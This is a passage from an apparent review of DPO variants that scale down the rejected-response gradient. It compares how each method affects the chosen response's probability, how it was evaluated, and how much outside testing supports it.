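| DPO-Shift | y+ higher, gap usually smaller | MT-Bench, comparisons with a reference answer |
| Gated DPO | y+ higher, gap smaller | Pilot with 30 prompts |
| GAW-PO | Not reported | 11 benchmarks with checkable answers |
| Sharpness-aware DPO | y+ and y− both higher | Win rates, refusals |
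| SimNPO penalty | Not reported | AlpacaEval 2 |

A large gap between the chosen and rejected responses is weak evidence for a method, because DPO can widen that gap while damaging everything else. A high probability of y+ is better evidence, but several of these methods raise it almost by construction, and y+ may not be worth imitating. Only tests of the model's own answers can show whether restraining the negative gradient improves them.

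By that standard, the SFT term has the strongest support. Pang and colleagues found a gain of 11 points over DPO on the same pairs, and other groups have also tested the term, including Razin and colleagues, who found its limits. Outside tests of DPO-Shift have had mixed results. It had little effect on y+ in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, but the results with uniform weights in the GAW-PO experiments support the general idea of scaling down the rejected half. For gating, gradient-based token weights, sharpness-aware DPO and the SimNPO penalty, the reported benefits come only from the groups that proposed them.
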